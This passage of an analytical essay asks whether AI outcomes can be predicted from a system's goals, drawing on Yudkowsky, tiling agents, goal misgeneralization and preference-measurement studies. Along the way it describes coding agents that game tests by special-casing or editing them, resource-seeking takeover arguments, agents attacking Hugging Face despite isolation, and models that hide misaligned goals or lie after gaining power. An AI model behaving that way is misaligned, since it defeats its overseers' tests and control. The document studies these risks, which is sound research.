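Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport, even without knowing where in the city they started. Most shortcuts for predicting a result, unlike knowing the friend's destination, also predict the steps along the way. For example, if a coin turns over every minute, a simple rule predicts which face will show after 100 minutes, and the same rule works for minute 37.

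For this prediction, Yudkowsky needs to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, is a good enough planner and knows the city well enough. A similar argument could set a bound on what an AI system will do:

1. The system competently pursues a goal.
2. We know what the goal is.
3. The goal rules out the results we fear.
4. The goal will last.
5. So the results we fear won't happen.

If this argument worked, it would cover untested inputs without anyone having to simulate the system's reasoning. But its premises have to hold for those inputs too, and a system that pursues a goal competently in every test may do something else in a new situation.

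The premises about having, knowing and keeping a goal depend on what it means for a real network to have a goal, whether researchers can find out what that goal is, and whether it persists in new situations or after further training. Premise 3 can fail even if all of those premises are true.

Competence also has to be very high if a task has many steps. In the toy game, an expert who finds the right option 99% of the time wins about 90% of games, but one who finds it 90% of the time wins only about 35%. Competence may also be uneven. A reader of Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* complains that discussions of AI safety switch between extremely powerful agents and systems better than people at some tasks and worse at others. An uneven system might be excellent at reaching its goal but poor at foreseeing how its methods would affect others.

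### Means and side effects

We can state premise 3 more exactly. Let $G$ be the set of all possible courses of events in which the system achieves its goal, and $F$ the set of those that include a result we fear. Premise 3 requires that the two sets have nothing in common:

$$G \cap F = \varnothing$$

If we know that a competent system has a certain goal, we can expect events to take some course in $G$, but we can't tell which one from the goal alone. A friend who gets us to the airport on time may have run a red light and hit a cyclist on the way. Normally we don't worry about this, because we assume that our friend also cares about cyclists, obeying the law and keeping a driving licence. Our confidence depends on many values besides the goal of reaching the airport.

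The same problem arises with the coding agent that has one failing test. We may know that it aims to make the test pass without knowing whether it will repair the code or cheat, so knowing its goal doesn't help if we're worried that the program still won't work.

Sometimes the designers haven't thought of the method at all. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search method modelled on natural selection) to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The algorithm's solution turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who predicted an oscillating signal from the researchers' goal would have been right, but the radio would have been very hard to predict from that goal. Soares and Fallenstein note that the algorithm wouldn't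 have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant.

A capable system can cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal even if most ways of achieving that goal are harmless, because it doesn't choose among them at random. Suppose that 1,000 plans would achieve a goal, and that only one does serious damage. A random choice would pick that plan 0.1% of the time. But if the damaging plan is also the fastest, a system that prefers faster plans will choose it every time.

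Soares and Fallenstein use this kind of reasoning to argue that most goals would put a very capable system in conflict with people. More resources help with nearly any goal, so such a system would have an incentive to take resources that people are using. We may even be able to predict an agent's means without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, we find a huge alien machine that contains superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine was for.

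A developer might try to make premise 3 true by forbidding particular methods. But if she forbids editing tests, the coding agent can still write special cases to pass them. *Advanced agent properties* predicts that this will happen repeatedly, because a system that gets better at finding ways to its goal will tend to find the nearest unblocked strategy. For prohibitions to be enough, she would have to cover every result she fears, including those she hasn't thought of. Alternatively, the system would need values that make it avoid harmful methods in general, and she would have to know that it had them.

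### Open and closed domains

Yudkowsky claims to know Kasparov's motives only "within the confines of the chess board". Every legal move in chess leads to another chess position, and every finished game is a win, a draw or a loss. If the result we fear is a loss for Kasparov, his goal of winning rules it out. Chess is a closed domain, meaning that we know all the possible actions and kinds of result in advance, even though there are far too many sequences of moves to list. An open domain may include actions or results that nobody has considered.

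A closed domain may also be small enough for people to master. In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategies can draw against a perfect opponent. Nobody can play better than that, so Vinge's Principle doesn't apply. Chess is closed, but too large for people to play perfectly, so we can predict that a stronger player will win without predicting their moves. Running a company and developing software are open domains. Someone may correctly predict that a company will make a profit without knowing what else it will do to the world.

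In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky considers a novice playing against the strongest chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he knows it won't knock the board over. He knows this because the program can only output moves and illegal ones are rejected, not because he knows its goal.

The computer is still part of the open world. In Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme example, a tic-tac-toe program might make its transistors work as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. No analysis of tic-tac-toe would include that option. A real tic-tac-toe program has no means of finding such a plan, but Bird and Layzell's search algorithm produced a radio with no concept of one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also supposed to be isolated. The claim that a domain is closed is therefore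 a claim about hardware, software and people, and it needs its own evidence.

Asking the system for its plan may not help if the plan relies on facts that people don't know. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution. If they trusted the designer's goal and skill, they could still predict that it would cool the house. But they could hardly have predicted that many 20th-century cooling systems would use gases that damaged the ozone layer.

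However, greater intelligence doesn't produce surprising solutions to every problem. *Advanced agent properties* limits the claim to "rich" problems, where more computation keeps leading to better solutions. If a problem has one very good solution and the weaker ones give no clue to it, a far more capable agent may do no better than a person.

Developers can also make a domain more closed by limiting an agent's permissions, as with the read-only test files. These limits make some feared outcomes easy to rule out, whatever the agent's goal is. They also prevent the agent from helping in ways its developers didn't foresee.

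### When a competent agent has a bad goal

Kasparov's supporters and opponents can both predict from his skill that he will win, though only his supporters want him to and his opponents may be worried. The argument from goals applies in both cases because competence makes a goal more likely to be achieved, whether or not anyone else wants that.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a system's goal is good, and thinks that if it is bad, the system's success would be a disaster. If the system wins the toy game 99% of the time, the chance of disaster is 0.10 × 0.99, or 9.9%. If the system chooses at random, the chance is about one in ten million. Being right about the goal therefore matters much more when the system is more competent. Soares and Fallenstein expect that superintelligent machines might carry out plans their programmers couldn't imagine, and warn of catastrophic damage if the machines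 aren't aligned with human interests.

We need more evidence to be confident that a system is safe than to be worried that it isn't. To be confident, we need to know that whatever method it chooses will avoid everything we fear. We need only a substantial chance that it will choose a harmful method to be worried. An argument for worry can therefore begin with a claim as vague as "most goals are easier to achieve with more resources", but that claim is far too vague to show that a system is safe, because we learn little from it about the system's particular goal.

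But the alarming argument assumes that the system competently pursues a lasting goal. A system without one may be dangerous in ways we can't predict from this argument. The argument about resources also assumes that taking them from people is the system's best option. Taking resources can provoke resistance, so a system that isn't powerful enough to win a conflict may do better by trading or asking for them. If the system values people's rights or consent, it may have no incentive to take resources at all.

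### Trusting a more capable successor

An AI system needs the same kind of reasoning when it designs a more capable successor or rewrites its own code, because it has to decide whether to approve the new system without knowing what that system will do. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*. Deep Blue's programmers were in a similar position when they decided to run it. They could conclude that it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible games.

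The problem also arises on a smaller scale when a chess player decides whether to think for another minute. She can't know in advance what she will think, or she wouldn't need to think it. She goes ahead because she expects to spend the minute trying to win.

One simple way for a system to evaluate a successor would be to work out what the successor would do in every situation and check each action. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the parent could do this, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. They credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) with naming this observation the Vingean principle. The parent has to reason about the successor's actions in general terms instead. In the theory of tiling agents, which studies agents that build successors similar to themselves, those actions appear only inside quantifiers, expressions such as "for every" and "there is". The parent tries to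 establish a statement like this:

$$\forall b\;\bigl(\text{the successor takes } b \;\Rightarrow\; b \text{ is safe}\bigr)$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and $b$ stands for any action. The parent doesn't need to know which actions the successor will take. For example, the parent could design a successor that takes an action only after proving that the action won't destroy a backup. If everything the successor proves is true, no action it takes will destroy the backup.

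The hard part is showing that everything the successor proves is true. If both systems use the same rules of proof, the parent has to show that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem prevents this. It implies that if a system of proof can establish "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for some statement P, it can already prove P. A system that could establish this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that destroying the backup is safe. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. A parent with stronger rules than its successor can prove the successor's rules sound, but then each generation has to reason with weaker rules than the last.

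A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests requiring every generation to act only on proofs in one fixed system and to pass this restriction on. This would stop later generations from improving their basic logic. It would also leave the parent relying on a system it hasn't proved sound.

That may be acceptable. People trust their own future reasoning without a proof that it is sound, and they usually manage well enough. In *Vingean Reflection*, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they consider them the best available formal model of reasoning abstractly about a smarter successor. They think the usual model of rational choice, which picks the action with the highest expected value, doesn't capture this kind of reasoning.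 Soares and Fallenstein add that many of the obstacles also appear in early attempts to replace proof with probability.

Recent work on self-improving systems uses both proofs and tests. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a system should be allowed to modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof. One could then prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing. Cambridge MLSys' *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which relies on tests that become harder as the agent improves. The researchers acknowledge that changing the tests is worrying, because a fixed test gives "improvement" a stable meaning. Harder tests may reveal faults the old ones missed, but they only sample what a successor will do, whereas the parent's statement is about every action the successor might take.

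## What it means for a network to have a goal

Predicting a system's results from its goal requires assuming that it has one. Nothing in a file of weights is labelled "goal", and people mean different things when they say that a network has a goal. Some mean only that its choices fit a utility function. Others mean that treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, or that something inside it represents a result and guides its actions towards that result. A network might also have many learned habits and no single goal. These accounts lead to different predictions, even for something as simple as a thermostat.

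### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every possible result. It fits a system's choices if the system always takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each result is. For a thermostat set to 20 °C, a function that peaks at 20 °C and falls off on either side predicts that the heater will come on in a cold room. For a chess engine, the function could give a win 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For the coding agent with one failing test, one function could give 1 to a passing test and 0 otherwise, and another could give 1 to working code and 0 otherwise. If the test is correct and the agent always repairs the code, both functions fit everything it does.

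Coherence arguments give a reason to expect a capable agent's choices to fit some utility function. Suppose a woman will always pay a penny to swap a cherry for a banana, a banana for an apple, and an apple for a cherry. After three swaps she has a cherry again and three fewer pennies. No utility function fits her choices, because it would have to value the banana above the cherry, the apple above the banana, and the cherry above the apple. Some people infer that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, since they presumably won't waste resources like this.

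Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains how to construct one. Treat everything the agent ever did as a single history, $h^*$, and let

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

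Whatever the agent did, its behaviour maximises $U$. Even the woman with the fruit maximises it, if $h^*$ includes her three swaps. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Since every behaviour has such a function, having one doesn't show that a system has a goal. The function is also useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do.

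We can make the claim meaningful again by limiting what the function may depend on and requiring the same function to work across many situations. If the function can depend only on which fruit the woman has, no function fits her, so she does not maximise one. The function should also be much simpler than a list of everything the system does. Then we can fit it to some of the system's choices and test it on others.

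Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn a similar idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a program takes through a small grid:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

$R$ ranges over the program's possible goals, which are the squares it might be trying to reach, and $d$ ranges over rules for moving that involve no goal. η is the probability of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. If the left-hand total is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. One path led reliably to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had since moved. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that a goal-directed agent produced this path. A program that had memorised one route, and got stuck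 when its starting point moved, scored about 7%. The method can therefore distinguish a program with the wrong goal from one with no goal. However, Langosco and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's objection as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. But even if such a force exists, a developer can't predict from it whether the coding agent will aim for passing tests or for working code.

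### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict a system's behavior that he called the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances, and predict that it will act on them. If these predictions are reliably correct, then on Dennett's view the system really does have those beliefs and desires.

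The stance works on the thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 20 °C and "believes" that the room is colder. But anyone who knows how thermostats work can make the same predictions without the stance, and can also predict what will happen if a wire comes loose. Taken seriously, the stance even predicts that the thermostat will close an open window to warm the room, when it will just leave the heater on. The stance is much more useful for a chess engine, because it lets us predict that the engine will win without following its calculations.

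The stance gives us good reason to expect that the coding agent will get the test to pass, but it's less clear which desire we should ascribe to the agent. A desire to pass tests explains why GPT-5 usually cheated under one *ImpossibleBench* prompt, but not why it hardly ever did under another. A desire to follow the prompt's plainest instruction might explain both, but we can't use it to predict anything unless we know how the agent will read each prompt.

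### Goals represented inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues define goals by what happens inside the system. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented within it. If training produces a network that does this, they call its internal objective the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective that training used to select the network. The two can differ because training only selects for good performance on the training data. After training, the network's outputs depend on its weights, not on the base objective.

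A thermostat represents a result that guides its actions. It stores a target temperature, and if we turn the dial to 22 °C, the room settles at 22 °C on both cold and mild days. But it isn't an optimizer in this sense, because it doesn't search through anything. A traditional chess engine is an optimizer. It searches several moves ahead and scores the positions it finds, for example by counting a knight as three points and a rook as five. This score is only a rough guide to winning. Suppose an opponent offers a rook as part of a trap that takes 20 moves to work, and the engine searches only ten moves ahead. If we predicted from the goal of winning, we would wrongly expect the engine to refuse the rook. It takes the rook, as we would expect if we knew how its search and scoring work.

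This account is attractive mainly because it might let us predict behaviour in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer's behaviour to keep serving its mesa-objective after a distribution shift, because it computes its actions from that objective. But they admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

It can also be hard to recognise an internal goal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a system can believe certain people are often denied loans without having this as a goal. Similarly, the coding agent must represent whether the test passed in order to use the test report, so finding that representation wouldn't show that a passing test is its goal. Researchers would need better evidence. For example, they could alter the representation and see whether the agent then worked towards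 the altered result, using whatever steps that required.

### Dispositions without a single goal

A disposition is a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances. The thermostat has two dispositions, to switch the heater on below 20 °C and to switch it off above that. These explain everything it does, and why it doesn't close the window. Hubinger and colleagues think most organisms, such as plants, are like this. Evolution gave them useful responses, but they aren't trying to achieve anything.

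Many chess engines combine dispositions with search. They retrieve opening moves from a stored list and search for a good move only when the list runs out. A commenter on *Contra strong coherence* observes that AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, reliably wins at Go without getting "distracted", but very little could distract it because it can only place stones on a board.

A coding agent has many more options, and it may respond to small differences in its instructions that have nothing to do with any goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) reports that language models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that feel arbitrary. If an agent is mostly a set of such dispositions, we can predict it quite well in circumstances like those we've tested, and it can look there as if it has a single goal. But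 we can't assume that it will find a new route to the same result in other circumstances, so we have no known goal from which to argue that its results will be safe.

### Separating goals from mistakes

To infer a goal from behaviour, we also have to decide how well the agent pursues it. A coding agent that special-cases a test may be trying to pass the test, or it may be trying to write working code and doing it badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't settle questions of this kind. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want, but the proof would apply equally well to a person studying a machine.

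Their observer knows the agent's whole policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function, $R$, scores each action in each situation. A planner, $p$, turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's reasoning and all its errors. The observer is looking for a pair that satisfies

$$p(R) = \pi$$

But any reward function can be part of such a pair, because we can choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

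Suppose that Ann always chooses cake over salad. At least three explanations fit:

| What Ann wants | How she chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | She takes what she wants most | Cake |
| Salad | She takes what she wants least | Cake |
| Nothing in particular | She takes cake whatever she wants | Cake |

Watching Ann for longer doesn't help, because the policy already covers every situation. The observer can predict all of Ann's actions perfectly and still not know what she wants, so perfectly predicting an agent's outputs isn't the same as predicting its values.

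The difference matters if the agent's competence changes. If Ann stops making mistakes, she will keep eating cake if she wanted cake, and switch to salad if she wanted salad. Similarly, if a developer makes a coding agent better at planning, its old behaviour may persist because it came from a goal, or disappear because it came from errors.

An obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation, and that it is simpler to suppose that Ann likes cake. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. They define the reversed planner, −p, as the one that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

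$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

If we reverse both what Ann wants and how she chooses, so that she hates cake and chooses what she hates, her behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. So simplicity gives us little reason to think she likes cake rather than hates it.

The explanation on which Ann wants nothing may even be simpler than a realistic one. It takes little more than a program for her policy π, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to produce π. A realistic account of a human being also has to specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires information beyond the policy, though they present this claim as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses a favoured explanation in a single symbol.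 Taking a program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Inferring a network's goal from its behaviour also requires such assumptions, and the ones that work for people may not work for networks.

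Looking inside the agent might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility. The first estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call Bob's bet, but anyone who reads them can apparently see what Alice wants. This relies on variables with names like "P_win" meaning what they seem to mean. A neural network's activations don't have names, so researchers have to work out what they stand for.

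### Telling the truth until a certain date

A separate problem is that real developers have seen only some of what their system will do. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test result before that date would fit both functions, so Arvan concludes that no research can reveal which one the model has learned until it's too late. The date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

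The article presents the argument of Arvan's longer paper in the journal *AI & Society*. The argument draws on two puzzles. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which means, roughly, green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green". Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. This person's past answers don't show whether by "plus" they mean addition or a rule that matches addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Arvan argues that networks are so complex that researchers must largely infer what they have learned by observing their outputs and internal activity, and that for every aligned function that fits these observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit too. He concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

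This last step doesn't follow. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, and only one of them is straight, but most people would still expect the next point to be on the line. A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses a similar example against arguments that count the functions that fit the data. Training doesn't pick functions at random, so we can't work out how likely each one is just by counting them.

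Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The training data fitted "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well, but the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. So training can favour one of the functions fairly consistently. This is only partly reassuring, since training may favour a function the developer didn't intend.

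Arvan also argues that training might favour bad functions, because a model that reasons strategically and has misaligned goals does best by hiding them, and so would pass its tests. This is a serious concern, but it depends on what training produces and can't be derived from the number of possible functions.

His own proposal is to control AI systems as we control people, with police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But these practices work only if a system keeps responding to incentives, and the evidence is also consistent with a system that will respond to them only until a certain date. The argument against relying on tests, if it succeeds, therefore also rules out relying on deterrence.

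### Whether reading the weights helps

Arvan denies that looking inside a network solves the problem, because any evidence researchers collect will come from a tiny fraction of the situations the model could face. This is true of recorded activations, but the weights also determine what the model does with inputs nobody has tried, so they aren't a sample of its behaviour. Arvan's two policies give different outputs for some inputs, so a network can't compute both with the same weights.

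A toy network makes this clear. Let $d$ be the year, and suppose that a positive output means telling the truth and any other output means lying:

$$y = 1 - w \cdot \max(0,\; d - 2025)$$

If $w$ is 0, the output is always 1, and the network always tells the truth. If $w$ is 1, the output is 1 through 2025, then drops to 0 in 2026 and keeps falling. Tests with dates before 2026 can't distinguish the two networks, but anyone can tell them apart by reading the weight, as with Agarwal's one-weight model.

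A network with fixed weights has no clock, so it can respond to the date only if its input contains the date or some clue to it. A developer can therefore test its response to a future date by typing that date into the prompt today. Faking convincing evidence that the system had gained power over humanity would be much harder, and, as Arvan points out, models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them.

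No one yet knows whether the difference can be found in a real network. Comparing two files of weights isn't enough, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the file without changing what the network computes. A language model also probably wouldn't store its treatment of dates in a single weight. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and that when they deactivated part of a model, other components sometimes performed its function instead. Searching through the inputs instead can take an infeasible amount of computation in the worst case.

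Arvan's argument is stronger when applied to the names researchers give to parts of a network. Like the component that tracked special-casing in recorded runs, a component they call "honesty" might not match its name in new situations.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of a network with an unexpected goal is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication.

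The agent's behaviour in training fitted at least three goals: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. Moving the coin ruled out the first. To distinguish the other two, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" was the better description. Scientists often deal with underdetermination this way, by creating a situation where competing explanations lead to different predictions, but this tests only the explanations that someone has thought of.

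The inside of the network suggested a different goal. The training method uses two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and seeing a coin had no discernible effect on it. A researcher who took this estimate to be the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall or return to it. This prediction would have been wrong every time, because the estimate guides the actor only during training.

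The agent may not have a goal in every sense. A utility function that increases as the agent moves right fits its behaviour and is simple enough to use for predictions, and the intentional stance works for the same reason. But Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate an internal search of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. A few dispositions, such as jumping over obstacles and otherwise running right, might be enough to explain the behaviour.

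Even "move right" may be slightly too simple, because the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. The coin may still have attracted it a little. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a small advantage for its own standard agent, but suggests that the agent may just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

The developers could still have found a warning by looking inside the network. Langosco and colleagues calculated how strongly each part of the picture affected the critic's estimate at the end of a level, and the wall mattered at least as much as the coin. That would have given the developers a good reason to move the coin and see what happened, although it wouldn't have shown that the actor would run through the wall.

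A developer who knew that the coin had never moved during training would also have had a reason to doubt that the agent's goal was the coin, even before reading the weights. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for an agent to reach them anywhere.

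## Whether measured values predict what language models do

Langosco and colleagues could list a few goals that fitted their CoinRun agent's behavior and build levels to tell them apart, but a language model might value too many things to list. Researchers instead ask it to choose between pairs of options, often thousands of times, and look for a ranking that explains its choices. If the ranking reflects stable values, it should predict how the model will choose between new pairs and what it will do when it isn't asked to compare options. There is much better evidence that rankings predict new choices than that they predict this other behavior.

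### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked each model which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to see whether the answer changed.

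They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. It gives each outcome $x$ an average utility, $m_x$, and a variance, $v_x$, which describes how much that utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. To compare $x$ with $y$, we first calculate the gap between them, $g$, and then the probability that the model chooses $x$:

$$g=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}, \qquad \Pr(\text{model chooses } x)=\Phi(g)$$

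The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over $10 equally often. If all three utilities fluctuate by the same amount, the gap between the horse and the $10 is 2, so the model should choose the horse about 98% of the time. Researchers can test this prediction by asking the model to choose between the horse and the $10.

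With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, but the fitted model has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, so it can't store a separate answer for each pair. It therefore meets the earlier requirement that a useful utility function be much simpler than a list of everything the system does.

The fit improved as the language models got larger. One measure of consistency is how often a model's preferences among three outcomes form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If every preference were a coin toss, 25% of triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and the utility they gave to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices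 they had held back from the fitting.

A measured ranking predicts new answers of the same kind, including for pairs the model has never seen. But Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it picks the option the model usually chooses. If a model splits 60–40 on a pair, someone who knew its utilities perfectly would still get the next answer wrong 40% of the time.

The rankings can also reveal preferences that a model may deny if asked directly. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the rankings don't depend entirely on the "A" or "B" format, although the models were still only describing what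 they would choose.

### Order, wording and permission not to choose

When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet valued two options about equally, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which option had that label. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick one option. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved the paper's predictions on held-out pairs.

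Their explanation is plausible, but the average describes GPT-4o's ranking, not its next answer. When a question is close, knowing which option is listed first helps more in predicting GPT-4o's answer than knowing its utilities.

The evidence on whether wording affects measured values is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and relabelled the options. The rankings given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. By contrast, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found significant limitations in surveys that try to measure which culture's views a model shares. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent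 a particular culture. They called for systematic checks of robustness.

Both findings could be right. The 500 outcomes include an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of $10, and a typing error is unlikely to change which of those two a model chooses. A correlation across the whole list can therefore stay high even if many close choices flip. Surveys about culture may contain more close choices.

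Forcing a model to choose can also make its preferences look firmer than they are. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values in the abstract. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral. If "A" and "B" had been the only options, the same models would still have produced a ranking.

### Stated and revealed priorities

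*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) measures a model's revealed priorities, which are those its choices imply, rather than the priorities it states when asked about its values. It uses AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas involving conflicts among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Each decision counts as a win for some values and a loss for others, and these results give each value a rating like a chess player's. Privacy generally rates near the top and creativity near the bottom. The paper reports that the ratings also help to predict risky behaviour in HarmBench, a separate benchmark. We would expect the ratings to transfer in this way if they measured real values, but a statistical link isn't enough to determine what a model will do in a particular case.

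Mahajan and colleagues compared stated and revealed value rankings on the same dilemmas. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about its stated values, which left only its clearer preferences in the ranking. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many, because they made too few definite choices to rank the values reliably.

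Clear stated preferences seem to carry over to the dilemmas to some extent. But a researcher could report a large or small gap between the same model's stated preferences and its choices, depending on which answers she allowed. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and in the Claude models it consistently made the match worse.

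Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models information about patients and asked separately for the probability of an illness and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would best explain each model's decisions. For example, if the penalty for a missed illness is nine times that for a false alarm, and the penalty for deferring is too high for it to be worthwhile, a consistent model would diagnose the illness whenever the probability it gave was above 10%.

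The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model, while the models' self-reported costs matched only 24% to 60%. This comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers apparently estimated them from the same decisions. Some models deferred almost every time in some tests, which made their decisions easy to match.

Changing the prompt was a harder test of the fitted costs. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs predicted fairly well how much the decisions would improve (a correlation of 0.56). When the researchers instead supplied the correct probability of illness, the prediction failed (a correlation of −0.26). The correct probabilities should have changed only the models' beliefs, but they also changed the costs implied by the decisions, and the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. So part of what looked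 like a model's values came from the way the question presented uncertainty.

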